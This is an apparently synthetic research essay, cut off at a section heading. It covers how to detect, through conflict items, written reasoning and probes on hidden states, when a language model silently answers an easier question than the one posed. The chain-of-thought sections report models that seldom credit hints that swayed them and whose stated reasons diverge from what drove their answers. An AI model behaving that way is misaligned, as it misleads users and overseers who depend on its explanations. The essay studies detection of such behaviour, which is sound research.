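# Detecting from a Language Model's Internals That It Has Answered an Easier Question Than the One Asked

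## What it means for a model to answer a different question

A language model can answer an easier question than the one it was asked. Suppose a newspaper passage reports that unemployment in a town fell from 6.1 to 5.8 percent over the spring, but the rest of the passage is a gloomy account of closed shops and a struggling café owner. A user asks the model whether unemployment fell, and the model answers "no". The answer is wrong, but it would be right if the user had asked whether the passage sounds cheerful.

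The *posed question* is the one in the prompt, and the *substitute question* is the easier one the model answers instead. Gloomy reports about jobs usually do report rising unemployment, so a model that went by tone would usually be right, and people would notice the substitution only when the tone and the facts disagreed.

A substitution is *silent* when neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning discloses it. There is little reason to expect disclosure. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions to which a user had attached a suggested answer. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71 percent of those cases, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference, so its acknowledgements were almost useless as evidence of influence. GPT-5.5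 did somewhat better, at 55 and 23 percent. A model trained to acknowledge such influence did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50, which is chance, in its final answer. A user's suggestion is simpler than a substitute question, but if models so seldom report an influence that is visible in the prompt, investigators need to look beyond what the model writes to find subtler ones.

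### Attribute substitution in people

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) gave the idea its name in psychology, *attribute substitution*. A person who has to judge one property of a thing, the *target attribute*, instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily, the *heuristic attribute*, and reports the result as if it were a judgment of the target. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), Kahneman's Nobel lecture, gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. The person may answer based on how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind, which is easier to judge than the actual proportion.

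People substitute an easier question when three conditions hold. First, the target attribute must be hard to bring to mind, which is why people do not substitute when someone asks for their birthday. Second, a related attribute must come to mind easily, either because people register it automatically or because something has just reminded them of it. Kahneman's list of automatically registered properties includes similarity, mood and whether a thing is good or bad, and the last of these is close to what "sounds cheerful" measures. Third, slower, deliberate thinking must fail to correct the error. Frederick used a puzzle to show how often this happens. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; how much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got it wrong, as did 164 of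 293 at the University of Michigan.

Kahneman regarded a 1973 experiment he conducted with Amos Tversky as an especially strict test. They wrote a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly, fond of corny puns and short on sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them, after learning that the sketch was based on old personality tests of doubtful validity. With such weak evidence, a sound forecast should rely on the sizes of the fields. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch so that Tom tended to resemble students in the smaller fields (the size and resemblance rankings correlated at −.65), so judging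 by size would produce a different ranking from judging by resemblance. The likelihood rankings correlated with the resemblance rankings at .97.

A companion problem gave much the same result. It described Linda as an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. When asked to rank descriptions by how well they fitted her, 85 percent of participants put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". When asked to rank them by probability, 89 percent did so, although the first description cannot be more probable than the second. These figures compare averages over groups of people, so they show that the group's probability judgments followed resemblance, but not how any one participant arrived at a ranking.

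The studies that have fared worst in replication are those in which an earlier question supplies the easy attribute. When college students reported how many dates they had had last month and then how happy they were with life, the two answers correlated at 0.66; in the opposite order the correlation was negligible. A sister study asked 100 participants about satisfaction with their relationship and with life as a whole, and the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.67 when the relationship question came first. When laboratories repeated this with 7,460 people, the correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. Among the 470 who answered these questions before any others, it was 0.41 in either order. A critical blog post, Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm*,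 reports that a major attempt also failed to reproduce the key finding behind the related claim that people consult their present mood when judging their whole life. Question order does matter in some surveys. In one, self-rated health and life satisfaction correlated at 0.313 when life satisfaction came first and at 0.643 when health did. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, set out a plan to repeat the 1973 Tom W. studies but had not yet collected their data.

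The evidence from humans makes it reasonable to look for substitution in language models, but it is too uneven to give much support to any particular claim that a model has done it.

### Does anyone really swap the question?

In the 2002 lecture, Kahneman described people as answering *as if* they had been asked something else. In a later passage that Econlib (2012) quotes, he said more literally that System 1, his name for the fast, intuitive part of the mind, "will find a related question that is easier and will answer it".

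Hazard (2019), in the LessWrong forum post *Prereq*, asks how anyone could tell whether the brain replaces a question with an easier one and answers that, or applies a rule of thumb that it keeps for questions of that sort. Both processes can produce the same answer. Hazard concludes that literal replacement may not happen much, but keeps the idea as a prompt for asking oneself, "Was I trying to answer something easier?"

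Work on mental effort also suggests that taking a shortcut is different from answering another question. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) list the steps of a full judgment: finding all the relevant cues, recalling their values, weighing them, adding up the results and comparing the alternatives. A person can save effort at any of these steps. Someone who considers only two of ten relevant cues has been lazy about the original question, and it would be odd to say that they had answered a different one.

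The objection is less serious for a language model than it might seem, provided the claim is modest. Saying that the model answered "does this sound cheerful?" can mean only that its answer depends on the tone of the passage, as an answer to that question would, and not on the direction of unemployment. Experiments can test this causal claim, which doesn't require the model to contain a representation of that question. The literal claim, that the model first converts one question into the other, needs separate evidence.

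### Shortcuts and substitutions

This idea is close to shortcut learning, an older and better-known idea in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes networks that learn decision rules which do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. The grass is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the right answer in training but is not what the task is about.

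A shortcut is a feature of the input, whereas a substitution is a claim about which question the output answers. In the unemployment case, the words "grim", "closed" and "empty" might each be a shortcut. If the model says "no" whenever "grim" appears but doesn't respond to other gloomy words, it has a shortcut, and it would be an overstatement to say it is answering "does the passage sound cheerful?" If it says "no" to gloomy passages whatever words make them gloomy, that claim becomes more plausible. Without some requirement like this, the idea of substitution becomes trivial, because one can turn any cue into a question ("does the passage contain the word 'grim'?") and say the model was answering it.

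Strong evidence about which cues a model uses can still leave open which question it is answering. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) studied GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for survey respondents. The model received a description of a person and answered as that person might. The experimenters ranked the attributes in the descriptions by how much each contributed to the answers, then withheld the top one. In 13 of 15 survey outcomes, the attribute ranked second became the leading predictor. This is good evidence that the model works down an ordered list of cues, but the ranking cannot show whether it was answering, for example, "what would this person think?" or "what do people of this type think?"

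*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, raises a broader concern it calls *mechanistic substitution*, in which the process behind an answer differs from the one the test's interpreters assume. It compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements. But an unexpected process doesn't always mean the model has answered a different question. A model might compare 6.1 with 5.8 by a method no economist would recognise and still be answering whether unemployment fell.

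### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

A gloomy passage and a wrong "no" are compatible with at least four explanations that involve no substitution.

The model may not know the answer. Perhaps it cannot work out from the passage which way the rate moved, and guesses. One would expect guesses to scatter, but they need not. When the persona experimenters withheld the three most influential attributes, 52.9 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers changed, against about 29.5 percent between identical repeated calls, and on average the answers moved towards a narrower and more common pattern. A model short of information can fall back on a stock reply with great regularity, so regular errors prove little. Substitution requires errors that follow the answer to the substitute question from one passage to the next. (A model that lacks the answer and fills the gap from the tone *is* substituting. Ignorance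 rules substitution out only when something else fills the gap.)

The question may be ambiguous. If unemployment fell over the spring but rose over the year, "no" is a fair answer to one reading. Psychologists have argued over such ambiguity for decades, and it remains the main objection to the Linda result. Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, jointly tested a wording that Hertwig expected to remove the error. The results supported Kahneman in two of three experiments on the Linda problem, but in only one on a similar problem about a man named James. Strack, Martin and Schwarz, who ran the dating study, studied 360 undergraduates and concluded in *Priming and communication* (1988) that conversational norms also govern whether people use an answer they have just given when they form the next one.

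Kahneman replied that educated people hardly take probability to be the same thing as similarity. In his view, they understand the question and fail to notice that they are answering a different one. As evidence, he could cite a group of 24 physicians who were shown their own errors of the Linda type. They did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. But the physicians may have first taken the question in its everyday sense and only later remembered that it was about probability. A model's apology after a correction is even weaker evidence, because it is only more output, and the results on credited suggestions give no reason to treat it as a report of what happened earlier. The way to avoid this ambiguity is to write questions that have only one reasonable reading.

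A third possibility is that the model favours one answer word. Some models answer "no" more often than the evidence warrants, whatever the subject. Such a model would answer "no" to the question about the gloomy passage and would still answer "no" if the user asked whether unemployment *rose*, whereas a model that relied on tone would probably switch to "yes".

Substitution is hardest to distinguish from misreporting, in which the model has the right answer but gives a different one, for example because it was instructed to deceive. A misreported answer can still depend on the fact. If the passage is changed so that unemployment rises, a model that consistently reports the opposite of the truth changes its answer too, whereas a model that goes by tone gives the same answer as long as the passage stays equally gloomy. Flattery is harder to classify. When a user remarks that unemployment has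 surely gone up and the model agrees, the answer follows the user's opinion and ignores the passage. This could be called misreporting, or a substitution in which the easier question is "what does the user think?". The answer depends on the user's opinion under either label, so an investigator should state what the answer depends on before choosing a label.

### The parts of a model that matter here

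Using a model's internals to tell these explanations apart requires a few terms. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, a head may bring in information from the position of "5.8" or the position of "grim".

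After the last layer the model converts the final position's hidden state into *logits*, one raw score for every token it could produce next. For a yes-or-no question the useful number is the *logit difference*:

Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no")

At the model's standard settings, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no" equals e^Δ, where Δ is the logit difference. The two answers are equally likely when Δ is 0, and "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no" when Δ is 2. The logit difference can therefore reveal a shift towards one answer even when the shift is too small to change which word the model outputs.

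Psychologists expect judgments of less accessible properties to take longer and to suffer more when the person is doing something else at the same time, but this test does not carry over to language models. A standard model sends every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so the time it takes to give a one-word answer does not indicate which question it answered. An "easier" question for a model has to be defined another way, for example as one the model gets right more often when asked it directly.

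Researchers study hidden states mainly with two tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the tone of a passage, from hidden states. *Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. *StateSwap* (2026) exchanged a single state between two framings of a multiple-choice question, which often changed the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B.

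### Worked out and unused, or never worked out

Substitution can take two forms, and the user sees the same "no" in both. In one, the model works out that unemployment fell and represents this in its hidden states, but still answers from the tone. The fault lies in the *readout*, the step that turns represented information into an answer. In the other, the model never works out which way the rate moved, so the readout can only use the tone.

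A model has "worked out" the answer to the posed question only if its hidden states represent the direction of the change. Traces of the figures 6.1 and 5.8 are not enough to show this, because both figures are in the prompt and almost any model's hidden states will contain some trace of them, even if the model has not compared them.

The Tom W. participants were in a similar position. Tom sounds like a librarian, but far more people study the humanities, so the participants needed to adjust their rankings. They were graduate students with statistical training, and Kahneman thought they could easily make this correction, but very few did. In a simplified version of the Linda problem, which asked only for a comparison of the two critical statements, the error rate fell dramatically among statistically sophisticated people and stayed high among the rest. The sophisticated group had the relevant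 knowledge, but the original problem had not prompted them to use it. This resembles the second form more than the first, though we cannot tell from written rankings whether some participants thought of the correction and set it aside.

An investigator can look inside a model to tell the two forms apart. In the first, the model computes the right quantity but ignores it, so a probe should find both the tone and the direction of change. In the second, the model never computes that quantity, so a probe should find only the tone. The second finding is harder to trust because a probe can miss information that is there. Changing the readout may be enough to fix the first form. Fixing the second requires getting the model to do the comparison, perhaps by writing it out before it answers. Even then, the first form can return if the model writes out the correct comparison but gives a final answer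 that still follows the tone.

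## Building questions on which the easier answer is wrong

Before looking inside a model for a substitution, researchers need questions on which a substitution would change the answer. The posed question and the substitute question have the same answer on a *congruent item* and different answers on a *conflict item*. In the unemployment example, a gloomy passage about rising unemployment is congruent, because "no" answers both "did unemployment fall?" and "does this sound cheerful?". A gloomy passage about falling unemployment is a conflict item, because the answer to the first question is now "yes" while the answer to the second is still "no".

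Congruent items cannot reveal a substitution, however many there are, because a model that relies only on tone and a model that compares the figures both get them all right. Their answers differ only on conflict items, which are few in ordinary test sets because a cue is only worth learning if it usually agrees with the truth.

The investigator should also write down the substitute question, and its answer for every item, before the test. If a model gets 80 items wrong, anyone who reads through the errors afterwards will find something that many of them share, such as a long first sentence or a mention of the weather. If someone tries twenty unrelated candidates for the substitute question, each with a 5 percent chance of fitting by luck, one will fit on average. When the question is written down in advance, its answers have to predict errors the model has not yet made. The question also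 has to be clear enough for two readers to agree on its answer for each passage.

### HANS, an early test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) first identified easier rules that a model might use, then built questions to test for them. The task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." A model could get this right without working out who paid whom, by checking that every word of the conclusion appears in the first sentence. McCoy and colleagues described this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and gave a reason to expect models to learn them: in MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. They then used templates to generate HANS, a dataset of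 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half.

Four models that did well on MNLI's own test set were almost always right on HANS when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10 percent, though random guessing would have scored 50. BERT, then a leading model, failed on every pair in which the subject and object were swapped. Crowd workers scored 77 percent when the conclusion did not follow and 75 percent when it did, so the pairs that broke the rule were not simply harder.

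HANS has a weakness that later designs can avoid. Every pair in it satisfies one of the rules, so the rules always give the answer "follows", and a model that always answered "follows" would get the same scores as one that used the rules. Only the models' good results on MNLI, where always answering "follows" would fail, rule this out. The rules also described BERT's behavior only roughly, since it scored 39 percent on one kind of word-overlap pair and 0 percent on another.

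McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and most of the models did very well. In one variation they left out the passive sentences from which the conclusion does follow, and BERT got every sentence of that kind wrong in testing. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, that a passive sentence never supports its conclusion.

### Altered riddles and the car wash

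Much newer models than BERT fail in a similar way on altered riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. A model that instead answers "what is the solution to the riddle this resembles?" will still mention the horse.

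Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. One hundred people got 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right, so the altered versions are not inherently harder. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, their one-sentence explanations relied on an unnecessary trick 90.8 percent of the time. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. If a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and *less* likely to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a remembered solution displaces the answer to the question asked.

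All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found much the same thing with 25 familiar puzzles and 149 altered versions. Its eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals and did far worse on the altered versions. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which included GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, all but three of the 75 riddles were solved by at least one model. Those riddles were unaltered, so the result cannot show whether later models have overcome the problem, because a model that remembers solutions would also do well on them.

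A question that spread online in February 2026 works on the same principle. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces several replies that recommend walking because the distance is so short. Walking is a sensible way for a person to travel 50 metres, but the car has to be at the car wash too.

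*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of oversight with 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version, an unstated requirement overrides the obvious cue. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement. For example, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry. Ten models answered correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time when the requirement applied, but they also answered as though it applied in 12 to 39 percent of the cases where it did not. Their misses were concentrated in scenarios like the car wash, in which some object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

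### Estimating how often the model goes by tone

The following example is constructed. Nobody has run it on a real model, and its figures are only illustrative.

An investigator writes 100 short news stories, each in four versions. Unemployment either falls or rises, and the rest of the passage is either cheerful or gloomy. The posed question is "Did unemployment fall?" and the substitute question is "Does the passage sound cheerful?"

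| | Cheerful passage | Gloomy passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Unemployment fell** | Congruent: trend "yes", tone "yes" | Conflict: trend "yes", tone "no" |
| **Unemployment rose** | Conflict: trend "no", tone "yes" | Congruent: trend "no", tone "no" |

The model gets 192 of the 200 congruent items right (96 percent) and 122 of the 200 conflict items (61 percent). Suppose that it produces each answer in one of three ways. A share *s* of its answers go by tone, a share *r* go by the trend, and a share *g* are guesses, with *s* + *r* + *g* = 1. On congruent items, going by tone and going by the trend both give the right answer, and half of the guesses are right too. On conflict items, going by tone gives the wrong answer. So:

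congruent accuracy = *s* + *r* + *g*/2 = 0.96

conflict accuracy = *r* + *g*/2 = 0.61

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* = 0.35. Because the three shares add up to 1, the first equation becomes 1 − *g*/2 = 0.96, so *g* = 0.08. The second equation then gives *r* = 0.61 − 0.04 = 0.57.

On this estimate, the model relies on tone about a third of the time. Its users might never suspect this, because if only one passage in twenty were a conflict item, as could easily happen in ordinary news, the model would be right 94 percent of the time.

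The estimate does not show whether the model had also worked out the trend when it based its answer on tone. It also depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

**The two halves are equally difficult.** A model that never uses tone (*s* = 0) could still score 96 percent on congruent items and 61 percent on conflict items if mixed signals made the conflict passages confusing. It might go by the trend on 92 percent of congruent items and guess on the other 8 percent, but go by the trend on only 22 percent of conflict items and guess on the rest. Confusion alone cannot push a score far below 50 percent, which is why the HANS results were such strong evidence, but it could explain a score of 61 percent. One check, which McCoy and colleagues used, is to see whether people find the halves equally hard. Another is to ask the model a question about the same passages that doesn't involve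 tone, such as what the later figure was. If it also does worse on the conflict passages there, they are harder to read.

**The model reads tone without error.** If it misjudges the tone of some passages, going by tone will sometimes give the right answer on a conflict item and the wrong one on a congruent item. With an error rate *e*, the difference between the two accuracies is *s*(1 − 2*e*) instead of *s*. If *e* is 5 percent, then *s* is 0.39 and *g* is 0.04, while *r* stays at 0.57 because it always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Ignoring these errors therefore underestimates *s*, but *s* cannot exceed 0.43, because the share answered from the trend is 0.57.

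**Guesses are right half the time.** In the full set, this is true even for a model that says "no" whenever it is unsure, because "no" is correct for half the items of each kind. It is not true if the investigator writes only gloomy passages, because the correct answer is then "no" on every congruent item and "yes" on every conflict item. A model that went by the trend 61 percent of the time and otherwise said "no" would then score 100 percent on congruent items and 61 percent on conflict items without using tone.

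This last assumption fails badly on the pairs that Li and colleagues wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 got essentially all of the conflict items right, where the unstated requirement applies, but only 82 percent of the congruent items, where the obvious cue points to the right answer. The formula gives *s* = 0.82 − 1.00 = −0.18, which is impossible for a share. The value is negative because the model favoured the cautious option, which was correct on every conflict item. All ten models have negative values for this reason. Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked flawless on conflict items alone, so a test needs congruent items too, even though they cannot reveal a substitution by themselves.

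Dividing answers into three kinds is also a simplification. Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) on trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. They varied the distance of each trip from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The models seemed to be adding the effect of distance to the effect of needing the car. If the need for the car had settled the matter, they would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance.

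If a model combines trend and tone like this, a better description uses the logit difference Δ:

Δ = *c* + *aT* + *bM*

Here *T* is +1 if unemployment fell and −1 if it rose, *M* is +1 for a cheerful passage and −1 for a gloomy one, and *c* is any general preference for "yes". The trend's effect on Δ is *a*, and the tone's effect is *b*. If *c* is near zero, the model gets a conflict item wrong whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The investigator estimates *b* as half the average change in Δ when a passage goes from gloomy to cheerful and the trend stays the same.

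So *s* = 0.35 describes the model only on these passages. Gloomier passages would probably give a higher figure. In a separate set of everyday scenarios, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 70.0 to 84.3 percent as they weakened the misleading cue.

### Writing the items

Swapping two figures reverses the trend without changing any other word, so "went from 6.1 to 5.8 percent" becomes "went from 5.8 to 6.1 percent." The verb should be neutral, because "fell" or "rose" would let the model copy the answer from a single word.

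Tone is harder to change because it is spread over the whole passage. Writers can change it one detail at a time, replacing sunshine with rain or a won football match with a lost one, but the details should have nothing to do with jobs. Closed shops, for example, are weak evidence that people have lost work, so a model that took them into account might be answering "is the local economy doing badly?" rather than "does this sound cheerful?".

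Versions of a story should also be the same length, or the model could be responding to the difference in length. If they match token for token, an investigator can later copy a hidden state from one version into the same position in another. Close matching takes effort. When Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from their first set of scenarios, only four met the standard they later adopted, and the two versions in a pair differed by about ten words on average. In their final 100 pairs, the difference was never more than two words.

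Half of the questions should ask whether unemployment *rose*, so that a preference for "yes" or "no" isn't mistaken for an effect of tone. The investigator has to decide beforehand what the substitute question predicts for these. A model that uses tone to judge the trend will change its answer when the question asks about a rise instead of a fall, but one that literally answers "does this sound cheerful?" will say "no" to a gloomy passage either way.

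All four versions of a story should go into the same set, either training or test. If an investigator trains a probe on some versions and tests it on others, the same sentence of figures will appear in both sets, and the probe may have memorised it. Margins of error should also be calculated with each story as a single unit. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, calculated theirs by resampling whole scenarios, because related responses are not independent and counting them separately overstates precision. In the constructed example, 400 independent items would give a 95 percent interval for *s* of about 0.28 to 0.42. The interval would widen to about 0.25 to 0.45 if the two conflict versions of each story always succeeded or failed together, and so did the two congruent versions.

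Finally, people need to check the edits. A change of tone must leave the correct answer unchanged, and a change of trend must reverse it. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found during scoring that some riddles had other valid solutions and had to loosen the marking. Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of a scenario and two more compare the versions side by side. Only 100 of their 141 candidates passed. They finalized the wording of each batch before showing it to any model.

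Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they had not intended. This removes ambiguity, but it also lets models' behaviour shape the test. Finding faulty puzzles with one model and testing others would avoid this problem.

Marking needs similar care if another model does it. Li and colleagues told a GPT-5.4 grader about the hidden requirement, then had it mark answers to scenarios with that requirement removed. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no mistakes when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response.

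### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a substitution is sometimes obvious there. For example, if a model writes at length about why 50 metres is too short a distance to drive, a reader can tell which question it is answering. Investigators should therefore read the reasoning on conflict items.

A model's written reasoning is most revealing when the model has to work something out before it can use a cue. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models with hints that they had to decode, for example by doing arithmetic. The models had not been told to hide the decoding, and they tended to write it out even when they could have done it without writing. Judging whether a passage sounds gloomy requires no such steps, so there may be nothing for the model to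 write down.

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from simpler hints. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular option, selects the cases where the model switches to that option, and checks whether the model credits the hint in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young repeated the test on 498 questions and twelve open-weight models, using somewhat blunter hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, with models crediting a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4 percent of the time and a claim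 about their own earlier answer 35.5 percent of the time.

A rough keyword count found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are what users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

All of these rates depend heavily on how disclosure is judged. Young's overall figure was 69.7 percent with one automated judge and 82.6 percent with another method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier result. Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* also failed to reproduce the earlier figure with a current model as judge, but came close with an older one, Claude 3 Opus.

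Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models, and all of them followed some wrong hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and seldom said so, although OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit such disclosures. The most worrying result for detecting substitutions is that all thirty models disclosed right hints less often than wrong ones, typically by 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after Redwood Research removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. A substitute question usually gives the right answer too, so a model's reasoning may reveal substitutions even less often on everyday questions than on conflict items.

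Tone is also a less obvious cue than a hint. Gema and colleagues gave fifteen open-weight models information about a user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. When an answer followed the preference, all fifteen models were less likely to mention tailoring it if they had inferred the preference.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can describe everything that goes on inside a model. That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but someone reading the explanation to detect a substitution will miss it whether the explanation is incomplete or false.

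Reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of reversed questions to fifteen leading models and one without the usual later training. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly said "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again said "no" in 126 of 200, arguing that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

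Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They suspect that these models lean towards an answer first and then find arguments for it, but acknowledge that rewording a question may instead make a model recall different facts. If the leaning is the cause, the models are favouring an answer word rather than answering a substitute question, but someone reading the reasoning would still have missed it.

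Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models give with the reasons their choices imply. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Each model also named the attribute that had mattered most. From 400 such problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They then multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. They took the attribute whose product most favoured the predicted choice to be the attribute that had really driven that choice.

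These weights predicted 80.4 percent of the choices on new problems. The attribute the model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when attributes were nearly tied. In a version of the comparison based on the models' actual choices, the models disagreed with the estimate in 42 percent of the closest cases but only 11 percent of cases where one attribute was well ahead.

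The weights are estimates, so a mismatch could mean that the estimate was wrong and the model's stated reason was right. Freedman and Toni tested this by deleting attributes from the problems. In 314 cases of disagreement, deleting the attribute estimated to drive the choice changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, and deleting the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0 percent of the time. The estimate was therefore the better guide, but the stated reasons were still informative. An investigator can use a stated reason to decide what to change next in the prompt, and then see whether the answer changes.

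## Reading both quantities from the model's hidden states

Conflict items measure how much a model's answers depend on tone, but not whether a model that answered "no" after reading a gloomy passage about falling unemployment had worked out that unemployment fell. Probes can help answer that question, provided the investigator knows what a successful probe does and doesn't prove.

### Fitting a probe

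The investigator first chooses a token position. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so if the passage comes before the question, the hidden states over the passage are the same whatever the question is. The model may not compare 6.1 with 5.8 until it processes the question, so investigators usually choose the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. That position also encodes the answer the model is about to give. If every question asked whether unemployment fell, a probe could appear to detect the trend when it was detecting the coming "yes" or "no". Investigators can avoid this by asking about a rise in half of the questions, so that the same trend does not always go with the same answer.

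The next choice is which layer to read. Trying every layer on the test items and reporting the best one inflates the result. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, chose the layer using only training items. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fixed the layer at two thirds of each network's depth when comparing models.

The investigator then runs the model on every item, saves the hidden state **h** at the chosen place, and labels it *y* = 1 if unemployment fell and 0 if it rose. The most common probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that unemployment fell:

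*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

Here **w** holds one weight for each number in **h**, and **w**·**h** is the sum of each number times its weight. Fitting means finding the **w** and *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖**w**‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second penalises large weights, which matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and the investigator may have only a few hundred items.

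A simpler probe uses the difference of class means:

**w** = (mean **h** when unemployment fell) − (mean **h** when it rose)

Each item's score is again **w**·**h**. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scales every hidden state to the same length, then uses a version of this formula for right and wrong answers. The formula needs no fitting, but it picks up anything that differs on average between the two groups.

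Finally, the investigator tests the probe on stories it has not seen, keeping all versions of a story in the same set, either training or test. Holding out a whole type of item is better still. Villuri and colleagues, whose test items came from 30 logical structures, trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, repeating this 30 times. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random passage about falling unemployment higher than a random passage about rising unemployment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

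### One probe for each question

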